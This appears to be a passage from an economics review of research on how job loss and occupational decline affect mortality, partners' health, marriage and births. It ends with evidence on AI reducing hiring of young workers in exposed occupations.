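The main worry is that firms lay off their least productive workers, who may also be the least healthy. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore compared men who had similar average pay and similar swings in pay before the layoffs. Many of the firms also had unions or laid people off by seniority, which left managers little choice about whom to lay off.

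They then ran a stricter test, comparing everyone at firms that had a mass layoff, including the men who stayed, with everyone at stable firms. A mass layoff raised a man's chance of losing his job by about 30 percentage points, so they divided the effect on the whole workforce by 0.3 to estimate the effect on those who left. If deaths rose by 4 percent across the workforce, for example, the implied rise among those who left would be about 13 percent. The estimates from this test were similar in size to the main ones. The division assumes that layoffs do no harm to the people who keep their jobs.

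Nordic researchers mostly study plants that closed completely, so employers did not choose which workers to lay off. But workers at those plants may already have differed from other workers. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, studied 33,070 Danish men whose plants closed between 1986 and 2002. To adjust for such differences, they estimated each man's probability, p, of working at a plant about to close, using his age, pay, industry, earlier hospital stays and other characteristics. They weighted each man in the comparison group in proportion to p/(1 − p), so a man with a p of 0.2 counted almost five times as much as one with a p of 0.05.

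Before weighting, the displaced men were 54 percent more likely than the others to die within four years. Weighting reduced the gap to 36 percent, so about a third of the raw difference came from the kind of men who worked at closing plants.

### Deaths in the first years and after twenty

Researchers in three other countries have made similar comparisons. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) uses every establishment closure in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. *In Sickness and in Health* (Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, 2021) studies Finnish closures in 1991–93, when the collapse of trade with the Soviet Union cut the country's output by 11 percent. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) covers older Dutch men and adjusts for how many of each firm's workers had died in the previous four years.

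| Country and job losses | Men's deaths soon after | Men's deaths in the longer run | Women's deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Pennsylvania), layoffs 1980–86 | +50 to 100% a year at first | +10 to 15% a year, 20 years later | Not studied |
| Sweden, closures 1987–88 | +44% over four years | No rise | No overall rise |
| Denmark, closures 1986–2002 | +84% in the year of closure, +36% over years 1–4 | +10% over years 1–20 | Not studied |
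| Finland, closures 1991–93 | +20% over five years | +12% over 20 years | No clear rise |
| Netherlands, older men | +0.60 percentage points over five years | | Not studied |

The later journal version of the Danish study gives slightly lower figures. The percentages don't show the large differences in the number of deaths. The Finnish men were under 50 when their plants closed, and their 20 percent increase amounts to 14 extra deaths per 10,000 men over five years. The Dutch increase amounts to 60, because the Dutch men were older and so more likely to die.

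The long-run column mixes two measures. The Danish and Finnish figures count all deaths since the closure, so early deaths make up part of the 10 or 12 percent. The Pennsylvania figure is the extra risk in a single year two decades later, so the effect is larger than it appears. Still, the Danish and Finnish gaps did not disappear, as they would have if closures had only brought forward deaths that were about to happen anyway.

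Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that a man displaced at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life if his extra risk of death lasted for the rest of his life, beyond the years they could observe. The estimate may be high for a typical layoff, since Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s and the men studied had held their jobs for at least six years. Men displaced after 60 had almost no lasting increase in mortality, perhaps because they could soon get pensions and Medicare.

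Losing health insurance cannot fully explain the rise in deaths after layoffs. Danish men kept free hospital care, but their deaths still rose by more than 80 percent in the year their plant closed. Finnish men also kept public health care, and their deaths rose too, though much less at first than in Pennsylvania.

Some studies found no harm. *A Systematic Review on Health Resilience to Economic Crises* describes earlier work on the same Finnish depression, in which Martikainen and colleagues found lower mortality among people from closed or heavily downsized workplaces than among those from stable ones. Gathmann and colleagues followed people for longer and included only workers who had a partner and at least a year in the job, which may explain the difference. But their early effect is small, and the disagreement is a reason to treat the Finnish result with some caution.

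### What the displaced died of

In Denmark, deaths from heart and circulatory disease rose by more than deaths overall. In Finland, these deaths were 44 percent higher among displaced men after five years and 15 percent higher after twenty. Browning and Heinesen found no effect on cancer, which makes the other results more credible because losing a job should not cause much cancer within a few years.

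The heart findings do not seem to show up in hospital records, possibly because many people who die of a heart attack never reach a hospital. *Job loss is bad for your health* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) found no increase in hospital stays for heart attack or stroke in the 12 years after Swedish closures, but it counted only people who survived. *Job displacement and stress-related health outcomes* (Browning, Dano and Heinesen, 2006) also found no effect on hospital stays for stress-related disease in Denmark. The 2011 Danish study found more circulatory deaths but no more circulatory hospital stays.

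Danish men who lost their jobs had many more suicides and suicide attempts in the first three years but no clear excess in the long run, while their alcohol-related illness stayed higher throughout. In Finland, displaced men had 30 percent more suicides over 20 years. Neither country had an American-style opioid market, so these deaths are good evidence that job loss causes despair even where it doesn't cause overdoses.

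The results for women are the main puzzle. Eliason and Storrie found no increase in Swedish women's overall mortality, but suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled for both sexes in the short run. Eliason (2015), in *Alcohol-related morbidity and mortality following involuntary job loss*, later found more alcohol-related hospital stays and deaths among both men and women after Swedish closures in 1990–99. Suicide and alcohol cause few deaths among women of working age, so even a doubling can be too small to detect in overall mortality, and the Swedish data don't show that job loss has no effect on women.

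### Partners

Finnish registers identify couples, married or not, so Gathmann and colleagues could also follow the partners of workers who lost their jobs. For every 10,000 men who lost their jobs, there were 110 extra deaths within 20 years, 69 among the men and 41 among their partners. The increase among partners became statistically clear only about eight years after the closure.

When a woman lost her job, neither she nor her partner became more likely to die. Women lost 20 percent of their earnings over the first five years and men lost 17 percent, so the difference in mortality isn't because women's jobs were easy to replace. Men lost more in euros, about 30,000 compared with 22,000 for women.

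Gathmann and colleagues tested several explanations for the partners' deaths:

- **Extra work.** Partners barely changed how much they worked.
- **Lost income.** The men's lost earnings could account for only 10 to 12 percent of the partners' extra deaths.
- **Bereavement.** Losing a partner does raise a person's own risk of dying, but allowing for it left the result unchanged.
- **Separation.** More couples split up soon after the man lost his job, but the difference did not last.

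Partners of displaced men were also about 44 percent more likely to need hospital treatment for alcohol-related illness within five years. Shared drinking or strain at home could explain part of the pattern, though the registers cannot show what happened inside a household.

The additional deaths occurred in couples where the woman had at least as much education as the man, and neither partner had a higher risk where the man had more. Gathmann and colleagues suggest that couples with clearly defined roles cope better. This explanation is speculative because it rests on a comparison of two groups, and couples differ in many ways besides education.

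These results make it more plausible that lost family support caused some of the extra deaths among older women after NAFTA, as Finkelstein and colleagues suspected. The Finnish study directly observed harm within families, but among workers' partners rather than their parents.

### Lost pay and lost standing

The Pennsylvania and Finland studies estimated how much of the rise in men's deaths the lost pay could explain. They multiplied the fall in pay by the relationship between earnings and death rates before any job loss.

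| | Pennsylvania, long run | Finland, first five years |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings lost | 15–20% | 17% |
| Rise in deaths for each 1% less pay | 0.5% | 0.27% |
| Rise in deaths predicted from lost pay | 7.5–10% | 4.6% |
| Rise in deaths observed | 10–15% | 20% |
| Share explained | 50–75% | about 23% |

The loss of pay was similar, but pay mattered less for survival in Finland. Public health care is one likely reason. The shares are probably too high in both places, because illness also lowers pay.

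Sullivan and von Wachter reduced this problem by comparing groups of men instead of individuals. They sorted men by age, industry, local job market and the size or pay level of their employer. Some groups could expect to lose more pay than others simply because their old employer had paid well. Deaths rose more in those groups, although the link between lost pay and deaths was 40 to 50 percent weaker than among individuals. This is the best available evidence that factory closures kill because factory workers lose unusually good jobs, but it isn't proof, since the groups could also have differed in how badly the layoff affected their health.

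They found that displacement raised mortality by a similar amount whether or not a man had worked in manufacturing. The result for men outside manufacturing is harder to reconcile with the findings for whole regions, where losing non-manufacturing jobs lowered deaths. Both can be true if losing a job harms the person who loses it, wherever they work, while a weaker local economy benefits everyone else, for example through cleaner air. But only about a fifth of the displaced men came from outside manufacturing, too few to rule out a fairly large difference between the two groups.

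Lost income also explains little of the damage to mental health. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers, concludes that unemployment lowers mental health and life satisfaction by more than the lost income would, and that the harm grows with time out of work. People's day-to-day mood often stays much the same. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their wellbeing can rise even if their income and routine don't change, presumably because retirement is more respectable than unemployment.

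Hospital data capture only the most serious cases. In Finland, displaced men were 17 percent more likely to receive hospital treatment for mental illness in the first five years, but the gap later disappeared. Displaced Danish men had a large early increase that later shrank but did not disappear. A Swedish study by Eliason and Storrie found no increase for men, possibly because it covered far fewer people than the Danish study.

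### What is known about office workers

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who did not work in offices. About 80 percent of the displaced Pennsylvania men had worked in manufacturing, and fewer than one in ten of the displaced Danish men had a long further or higher education. Few register studies report deaths among displaced office workers separately. Measuring their mortality would require a very large sample, because educated people rarely die at working age.

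The most relevant study of office workers facing job loss is Whitehall II, which has followed British civil servants since the 1980s. After the government decided to privatise one of the 20 departments taking part, Jane Ferrie and colleagues compared its staff with those of the other departments. Before anyone had lost a job, while the staff were waiting to learn what would happen to them, their self-reported health worsened relative to that of the other civil servants. Changes in smoking, drinking and exercise did not explain this.

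Ferrie and colleagues followed up with the same people about 18 months after the sale. People who were unemployed had more symptoms of anxiety and depression and saw their doctors more often than those who had found secure work. People in insecure new jobs did about as badly as the unemployed. Those who had left work permanently were mostly as well as the securely employed, though more of them had a long-standing illness. Financial strain explained little of the difference.

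This is fairly strong evidence that the threat of losing an office job harms mental health. It provides no evidence about deaths, because it covers only a few hundred people and relies mostly on self-reports. It also makes the before-and-after comparisons in the register studies seem to underestimate the harm. If staff are already unwell before a closure and some who keep their jobs are harmed too, counting deaths only among people who leave will miss part of the harm.

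Other studies follow people whose whole occupation shrinks, which may resemble AI displacement more closely than a plant closure does. Hernnäs (2024), in *Mortality, Morbidity, and Occupational Decline*, studied 875,101 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and working in 1985 to see whether they died earlier if employment in their 1985 occupation later fell by more than a quarter.

Sweden redrew its list of occupations in the 1990s, partly because some were disappearing, so Swedish figures on which occupations shrank are unreliable. Hernnäs instead used American data on the same occupations and took account of official American forecasts, to focus on declines that workers could not easily have foreseen. Swedish workers in the occupations that shrank in America were 6 percent more likely to die by 2015, after adjusting for education, earnings, industry and the past death rate in their occupation.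 Since about 5.8 percent of the sample died, that is roughly 35 extra deaths per 10,000 people over 30 years.

Hernnäs also gives a larger figure of 20 percent, which is 6 percent divided by 0.30. The division adjusts for the fact that workers in these occupations were only 30 percentage points more likely to be in an occupation that Swedish records show as shrinking. But those records put 39 percent of workers in shrinking occupations, which Hernnäs considers an artefact of the new list. If many of those workers were mislabelled, dividing by 0.30 overstates the effect, so the 6 percent figure is safer.

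Among women, deaths from alcohol, drugs and suicide were 38 percent higher. Among men, deaths from heart and circulatory disease were 7 percent higher, though that estimate is imprecise. The harm was greatest among the lowest-paid workers in each occupation.

Edin, Hernnäs and colleagues used the same data and found that occupational decline cost the average worker only 2 to 5 percent of earnings over 28 years. The lowest-paid third in each occupation lost about a tenth. Many people in a shrinking occupation never lose a job, because employers can shrink it by not replacing people who retire or leave. A slow decline therefore reduces earnings much less than a closure does, but it still seems to have caused some deaths.

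Even this study is mostly about factory work. About 61 percent of the workers in shrinking occupations were in manufacturing, compared with 23 percent of other workers, and only about 5 percent of those in shrinking occupations had a college education. The study shows that an occupation's decline can harm health without a sudden layoff, but not how a decline in accounting or legal work would affect better-paid, better-educated workers.

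Wada and colleagues compared death rates by occupation among working-age men in Japan before and after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–99. Death rates among managers and professionals, which had been low, rose in the late 1990s, while those in most other occupations kept falling. Suicide contributed to the increase. The researchers could not tell who had lost a job, so longer hours or new pressures on managers who kept theirs could explain the rise equally well.

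### Why education might protect

Evidence on education is mixed. The review of economic crises describes a study by Montgomery and colleagues of unemployment and mortality among men in Sweden. During the crisis of the early 1990s, unemployed men at every level of education were more likely to die, with the largest increase among those with only compulsory schooling. By 2001, after the crisis, the relative increase was larger among the better educated.

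The reversal probably reflects who was unemployed. In a deep recession, healthy people lose their jobs too. In good times, fewer educated men are out of work, and illness is more likely to be the reason. The study also compared men with and without jobs, rather than workers from closed and open firms, so illness could explain part of the gap in both periods.

Educated people's most certain advantage is that they are healthier to begin with, so they have fewer extra deaths even when job loss raises everyone's risk by the same percentage. In Denmark, job loss raised deaths by 36 percent over four years. An increase of that size would add 36 deaths per 10,000 people in a group that would otherwise have 100, but 18 in a healthier group that would otherwise have 50. The difference comes from the healthier group's lower risk of dying before the job loss, and doesn't show that educated people cope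 better with losing a job.

Education could most plausibly make the shock itself smaller by speeding re-employment. Henry Farber found in American surveys that displaced college graduates were more likely than less educated workers to have a job again a few years later. In Pennsylvania, once Sullivan and von Wachter accounted for how much each man's earnings had changed, the remaining effect of displacement on deaths was small and could have been zero. Men who regained their old pay seem to have escaped most of the harm. Some of them may have done so because they stayed healthy, so the benefit of a good new job is probably smaller than this suggests.

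The case for savings is weaker. Two Swedish studies of lottery winners disagree on whether money protects health. Cesarini and colleagues found that windfalls did not reduce mortality, while Lindahl found that they improved health. Savings could matter more in the United States, where a laid-off worker may have to pay for health insurance, and they can give someone time to wait for a suitable job. But they wouldn't replace the standing that work gives people, and the Whitehall results suggest that money worries are only a small part of the distress.

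If re-employment matters most, education protects people only as long as other employers want what they know. Few employers outside mining wanted the skills of American coal workers. An accountant laid off by one firm can usually move to another, but if AI made accounting work cheap everywhere, that accountant would be in a position more like the coal workers', though with better health and probably more savings.

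## Marriage and births after men and women lose work

Job loss also affects whether people marry and have children, but not always in the same direction. In the United States, births fell where men lost factory jobs and rose where women did. Austrian and Finnish women who lost their jobs had fewer children, while Danish women whose employers faced Chinese competition had more.

### Lower income and cheaper time

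Lost work has two opposite effects on births. A couple with less income can afford less of everything, including children. But raising a child also takes time away from work, and giving up that time costs less when the job pays less or no longer exists. Roughly, the cost of a child in one year is

cost = g + t × w

where g is what the parents spend on the child, t is the share of a working year that the parent looking after it gives up, and w is that parent's full-time pay.

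In a hypothetical couple, the man earns $50,000 and the woman earns $30,000. A child would cost them $8,000 a year, and she would work half-time to look after it. The table shows what happens if one of them loses a job and finds another that pays 40 percent less.

| | Couple's full-time pay | Cost of a child | Cost as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their jobs | $80,000 | $23,000 | 29% |
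| He loses his job | $60,000 | $23,000 | 38% |
| She loses her job | $68,000 | $17,000 | 25% |

If the woman in a couple would work half-time to look after a child, her job loss makes having one easier to afford, while the man's makes it harder. These effects would reverse if he were going to work half-time instead.

The economist Gary Becker argued that couples gain most from marrying when one partner specializes in paid work and the other in the home, so a fall in men's pay relative to women's makes marriage less attractive. The sociologist William Julius Wilson put more weight on the number of men with secure jobs, whatever women earn. Losing a job also makes later pay uncertain, so a woman who has to prove herself to a new employer may put off having a baby even though she would give up little pay by having one now.

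### When men lose factory jobs and when women do

American factories employ men and women in different industries, which makes it possible to separate the two kinds of job loss. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, split each commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports into two parts:

E_i(men) = Σ_j (1 − f_ij) × s_ij × g_j

E_i(women) = Σ_j f_ij × s_ij × g_j

f_ij is the share of women among industry j's workers in place i, and the other terms are the same as in the original exposure formula. If a quarter of the furniture workers in the invented town of Alder are women, 4.5 of the 6 points of exposure from furniture come from men's jobs and 1.5 from women's.

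The study covers adults under 40 in 722 zones from 1990 to 2014. One unit of exposure is about what the average zone experienced in a decade. The table shows the effect of one unit over ten years, first as it actually fell on both sexes, then as if it had fallen entirely on men's jobs or entirely on women's.

| Outcome | Overall | Men's jobs only | Women's jobs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married (percentage points) | −1.0 | −3.6 | +2.0 |
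| Births a year per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried (percentage points) | +0.5 | +3.3 | −2.6 |
| Children in poverty (percentage points) | +0.6 | +2.1 | −1.1 |
| Deaths of men aged 20–39 per 100,000 over ten years, relative to women | +64 | +190 | −77 |

In 1990 there were about 87 births per 1,000 women in their twenties and thirties, so a unit of exposure falling on men's jobs cut births by about 5 percent. The estimated effects of women's job losses on child poverty and young men's deaths are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but those on marriage and births are clear. The estimates imply that births fall overall unless at least about 70 percent of the exposure falls on women's jobs. In the China shock, 60 percent fell on men's jobs and 40 percent on women's.

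Chinese imports destroyed about as many factory jobs among young women as among young men, but men fared worse because they also lost more jobs outside manufacturing. Among people aged 18 to 25, women who lost work mostly went back to school, while men were more likely to be neither working nor studying.

For each unit of exposure, the share of young women who had never married rose by 1.2 percentage points, while the share with children at home fell by only 0.7 points. A larger share of mothers were therefore single, and more children grew up poor.

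The extra deaths among young men amount to about six a year per 100,000, relative to women. Drug and alcohol poisoning accounted for 30 percent of them, and about a third were from HIV, which can spread through shared needles. Homicides probably rose too, but suicides did not. The deaths explain only about 14 percent of the fall in men's share of young adults living in exposed places. Other men may have moved away or gone to prison.

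Autor and colleagues can't tell whether Becker or Wilson was right, because men's pay fell both in absolute terms and relative to women's. If a shock cut men's and women's pay equally, Wilson's theory would predict fewer marriages, while Becker's would predict little change.

### More pay for men, but not more marriage

If births fall when men lose good jobs, they should rise when men gain them. Dan Black and three co-authors found that births rose along with men's earnings during the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s. Marriage also increased during that boom. In the 2000s, hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas created a similar boom in other regions. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson found that births rose there too, but marriage didn't.

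One likely reason is that by the 2000s fewer couples thought they had to marry before having a child. Autor and colleagues conclude from the fracking result that bringing back well-paid work for men may not restore marriage rates, even if losing that work helped to lower them.

Industrial robots also seem to have changed family life. Anelli and co-authors (2024) found that American regions that adopted more robots had more divorces, more births outside marriage and fewer births within it. A study that counted only total births could miss most of the effect on births, because births outside marriage rose as births within it fell. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026) review this work alongside their own in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*.

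### Danish women exposed to Chinese imports

Regional studies cannot show whether the women who had fewer children had lost work themselves, had partners who lost work, or only lived in the affected region. Danish registers can distinguish these groups because they cover employment, marriages, divorces and births.

European quotas limited imports of many Chinese textiles and clothes. Many of these quotas ended in 2002, after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and others ended in 2005. *Globalization, Gender, and the Family* (Keller and Utar, 2018) followed about 10,000 people who worked full-time in Danish textile and clothing firms in 1999. Nearly half worked for firms whose products the quotas protected. These workers were similar to the others in age, pay and number of children, and the two groups had similar trends in marriage, divorce and births in the 1990s.

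After 2002, exposure raised the probability of having a baby by about 9 percentage points, or just over a quarter, among women who were unmarried and under 37 in 1999. The increase was 13 points among those who had been living without a partner. Unmarried women also became about a quarter more likely to marry, and married women less likely to divorce. Men's fertility did not clearly change, and the yearly marriage rate of exposed men was, if anything, lower.

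Men and women were about equally likely to lose their jobs at the exposed firms, and they lost similar amounts of pay from those firms. But over the next six years women lost almost 85 percent of a year's salary in total, while men had no clear loss. Having children probably caused part of the women's loss, rather than the reverse, because parental leave interrupts a career.

Denmark's benefits help explain why lower earnings did not reduce births. Keller and Utar found that unemployment insurance and other transfers kept exposed workers' total personal income from falling in the long run. Danish mothers could also take up to 64 weeks of job-protected leave. Benefits made up the lost income, while women still gave up less in earnings than before when they took time off to have children. American benefits replace much less of workers' lost income. This is a plausible reason why Chinese imports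 lowered marriage overall in the United States but not in Denmark, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to. The Danish estimates are for women whose own jobs were at risk, so they correspond to the last column of the American table, where marriage and births also rose.

### Women who lost jobs in Austria and Finland

Two studies of plant closures found that women had fewer children after losing their jobs. Emilia Del Bono, Andrea Weber and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer compared Austrian women whose firms had closed with similar women whose firms had not. Job loss reduced births by 5 to 10 percent over the next three to six years, mostly among women in skilled occupations. Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu found about 3 fewer children for every 100 Finnish women who lost their jobs, mainly among the highly educated. Couples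 in which the man lost his job had about as many children as before, even though they lost more income than couples in which the woman did.

Damage to women's careers therefore seems to explain the fall in births better than lost income does, at least in countries with generous benefits. An educated woman who has lost her job may want to re-establish herself before taking parental leave, because time away could hurt her career more at a new firm than at her old one.

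The exposed group in the Danish study includes women who kept their jobs and could take leave from them, whereas every displaced woman in the Austrian and Finnish studies had lost her job. Only about one in eight of the Danish textile workers had a college education, so few had the kind of career that the Austrian and Finnish results are mainly about.

That explanation is incomplete. In a 2026 revision of their Danish study, Keller and Utar report that women in their late thirties were especially likely to have a baby after the shock displaced them. High-earning women in leadership positions and women who needed to retrain were central to this result. Starting again in a new job would have taken several years, and they had little time left to have children. An earlier version of the paper emphasized younger women instead.

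Age might explain why the findings differ across the three countries. A woman of 30 can rebuild her career first and have a child later, but a woman of 39 mostly can't. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing women of the same age and occupation across the three countries.

### Robots and education in Sweden

Swedish evidence covers many more people but measures job loss less directly. Matysiak and colleagues used registers of Sweden's population aged 18 to 45 from 1994 to 2017. They measured how many robots per worker each industry had added since 1993, beyond what its output growth would predict. They estimated how the chance of a first child, a marriage or a divorce changed for workers in industries that had added more.

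The average effects on people who still had jobs were close to zero, but they combine opposite effects at different levels of education. The table shows the change for each one-standard-deviation increase in robots.

| Education | Men: first child | Men: divorce | Women: first child | Women: divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to upper secondary school | −6% | +6% | +1% | +5% |
| Some further education | −1% | −5% | −3% | +3% |
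| University degree | +5% | −12% | +3% | −14% |

Matysiak and colleagues conclude that robots lowered births among less educated men and women, though the evidence is clearer for men. The chance of having a first child fell among women with some further education but hardly changed among women with the least education.

The effects were larger for people who had worked in a robotized industry and were now out of work. Among them, women were 10 percent less likely to have a first child, and men were 9 percent less likely. Swedish firms may install robots for reasons that also affect family life, such as falling demand. To reduce this problem, a second analysis used only the part of robot growth that matched robot growth in the same Finnish industries. It found that the chance of having a first child was 12 percent lower for women and 17 percent lower for men. Men who had left these industries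 were also 13 percent less likely to marry.

Robots generally replaced routine manual tasks and increased demand for people who could program, maintain or supervise them. Educated workers in the robotized industries had more children, probably because their pay and security had improved. The table is therefore not evidence that a degree protects people who lose their jobs, and the study does not show what would happen if a technology replaced the work of graduates.

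Research on European regions, also reviewed in the Swedish study, similarly found that robots reduced births in industrial regions with few skilled workers and increased them in prosperous, highly skilled regions.

The Swedish study's main gap is that the registers did not identify couples living together without marrying until 2011. Many couples in Sweden have children without marrying, so robots could have led some people to live together instead of marrying, and the marriage results would look the same as if they had stayed single.

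### Births delayed and births that never happen

Most of these studies measure births over a few years, so they cannot show whether women ended up with smaller families. The American result could mostly reflect postponed births. The share of women aged 18 to 39 with children at home fell in exposed zones, but some of those women were in their early twenties and could still have children later.

The Danish increase has the opposite problem, because some women may have had a baby a few years earlier than they'd planned. The gap in births between exposed and other unmarried women was widest from 2002 to 2004, and the study ends in 2007. Births to women in their late thirties are more likely to be ones that would not otherwise have happened, because few of these women could have waited much longer.

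The Finnish estimate of 3 fewer children per 100 women comes closest to measuring births that never happened, because the researchers followed couples for years after the closures. It is also small, a reduction of less than 2 percent if 100 women would typically have 180 children.

Postponement is part of the recent fall in American births. Myers and Hooper (2026) report in *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* that between 2007 and 2024, birth rates fell by 70 percent at ages 15 to 19 and by 47 percent at ages 20 to 24, but by only 7 percent at ages 30 to 34. At ages 35 to 39 the rate rose by 14 percent. But births at older ages have so far replaced only some of those lost at younger ages, and the final family size of women now in their twenties won't be known until the 2040s.

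Delays in family formation can also become permanent, as seems to have happened for some cohorts who started work in bad economic years. Matysiak and colleagues expect generative AI to cause "further substantial postponement" by making it harder for young people to find a first job. Their data end in 2017, so they could not test this prediction.

### Can job losses explain the fall in births since 2007?

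The US general fertility rate, the number of births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, stayed between 65 and 70 from 1980 to 2007. By 2024 it had fallen 22 percent, to 54. Myers and Hooper argue that any proposed cause must be large enough to explain the decline, have begun around 2007, and have affected nearly every group of women, because births fell among almost all of them.

Chinese import competition was too small to explain most of the fall in marriage and births. Autor and colleagues calculate that it reduced the share of young women who were married by 2.4 percentage points between 1990 and 2014, about a seventh of the total fall. The same calculation for births gives about 4 fewer a year per 1,000 women in their twenties and thirties. The general fertility rate fell by about 15 births per 1,000 women after 2007, so import competition would explain at most about a quarter of that decline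 even if its whole effect had come after 2007. Much of the effect came earlier, when the national rate was steady. The estimate also measures the difference between more and less exposed areas, not the national total.

The Great Recession fits the timing of the fall in births better. Births usually fall in recessions, and Daniel Schneider found that they fell most through 2011 in the states with the most foreclosures and unemployment. Births kept falling throughout the expansion of 2010–19, though forecasters had expected them to recover with the economy. One possible explanation, from the demographer Nathan Seltzer, is that a lasting loss of factory jobs worsened many workers' prospects, which did not recover even when unemployment fell.

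Sweden's total fertility rate also dropped, from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024. Matysiak and colleagues judge that robots contributed negligibly to the drop, because their effects were small, applied mostly to manufacturing workers and partly cancelled out across education levels. They add that robots might have a larger effect on births in countries with weaker benefits.

### The case for smartphones

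Smartphones are the main rival explanation, because they spread quickly among all kinds of people after 2007. From June 2007 to February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with an AT&T contract, and the company's mobile broadband network did not reach every county. Myers and Hooper compared births between 914 counties where the network covered more than 90 percent of people and 1,399 where it covered less than 10 percent.

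The researchers estimate that access to the iPhone cut births by 4.5 to 8.0 percent at ages 15 to 19 and 3.2 to 6.6 percent at ages 20 to 24. The general fertility rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women between 2007 and 2011, and they attribute 33 to 52 percent of that decline (2.1 to 3.2 births) to the iPhone. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet sell the phone, had no such effect on young women's births in 2008–09. The researchers suggest that births fell because young people spent less time together in person, watched more pornography and found information about contraception more easily.

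The comparison has serious weaknesses. The covered counties were much more urban than the uncovered ones and had a median household income of $74,000, compared with $56,300. One of the two methods reweighted the uncovered counties to resemble the covered ones, which left the equivalent of only 77 counties for comparison. Births among the youngest women had begun to fall in the covered counties a year before the iPhone went on sale. There was also no effect among Black women, which is hard to explain if phones changed how young people in general spend time together.

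Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, argues that the estimate may partly reflect the recession, because the housing crash hit urban areas especially hard and those were the areas AT&T covered. Myers and Hooper controlled for unemployment, income and house prices, but those controls may not fully capture how differently the recession affected city and rural births. Dowd proposes checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts foreclosures. If it does, the comparison probably reflects the recession.

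Dowd also doubts that the iPhone could have had so large an effect so early. In 2011 only 12 to 13 percent of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned one. By Myers and Hooper's own calculation, births among couples in which at least one partner had an iPhone would have to have fallen by 14 to 37 percent to produce that effect. The effect on each couple could be smaller if iPhones also changed the social lives of people who didn't own one, for example because their friends stopped going out.

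Even if the estimate is right, it covers only the iPhone's first four years. The drop of 2.1 to 3.2 births attributed to the iPhone is 14 to 21 percent of the total fall up to 2024. Phones have become far more absorbing since 2011, so their total effect could be much larger, but the comparison cannot measure it because every carrier now sells the iPhone.

Evidence from other countries makes a wholly American explanation for the decline in births less likely. *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) finds that teenage births began to fall sharply around 2007 in countries with very different incomes and policies, and attributes this to smartphones. Most teenagers have no career to lose, so job shocks are a poor explanation for this part of the decline. But the financial crisis also spread worldwide at about the same time, and teenage births are only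 a small share of all births.

Phillip Levine, an economist who studies fertility, described the iPhone as "an example of the kinds of social influences" behind the decline in births, according to Axios' *The iPhone lowered the birth rate, new paper finds* (2026). That claim is easier to defend than any exact percentage. Job losses probably contributed too, especially during the recession and among men without degrees, but their measured effects are too small or came too early for them to be the main cause.

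### Working from home and having children

Remote work may be one of the few recent changes in employment that has raised births. Most jobs that people can do from home are computer work, which AI may be able to take over.

*Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) studied the link between remote work and fertility in three ways. The weakest is a comparison using surveys across 38 countries, in which women had 0.32 more children when both partners worked from home at least one day a week than when neither did. People who have children, or want them, may look for remote jobs.

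In a survey of American workers about lasting changes in remote work, women aged 20 to 39 said that gaining the ability to work from home would raise the number of children they planned by 0.15, and that losing it would lower the number by 0.10. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but these answers at least concern the same person with and without remote work.

The third approach used actual births. Between 2017–19 and 2023–24, the share of job advertisements offering remote work rose much more in some occupations and states than in others. For women aged 25 to 40, each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 4.5 percent higher birth rate. If remote work caused the difference, it added about 68,000 American births in 2024, or roughly 2 percent of the total. Occupations that shifted to remote work may also have had better pay or more security after the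 pandemic, so the effect could be smaller.

Under the formula for the cost of a child, losing a remote job could have a different effect from losing a factory job. Suppose the woman in the invented couple worked from home and would give up only a quarter of a working year for a child instead of half. A child would cost the couple $15,500, or 19 percent of their pay. If she lost that job and found one on site for $18,000, she would earn less but have to give up half a working year. The cost would rise to $17,000, or 25 percent of the couple's lower pay. This is only a calculation, because nobody has yet measured births among people who lost remote jobs.

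## What AI has done to jobs so far, and earlier cohorts who missed a first job

By late 2026 AI had not caused job losses in the United States on the scale of the factory and mine closures, but payroll records show that employers are hiring fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can do. Studies of laid-off workers are an imperfect guide to what happens to people who never get a first job. People who left school during a recession are a closer match.

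### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed figures come from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and measured employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

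| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed group | +4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | −11% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. But young people's employment in the exposed occupations fell from an index of 100 to 89. If it had kept pace with the rest, it would have risen to 110, so it is 19 percent lower than it would have been. The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025, so the gap is still growing.

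The gap comes from hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022 workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and among young people the decline has been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

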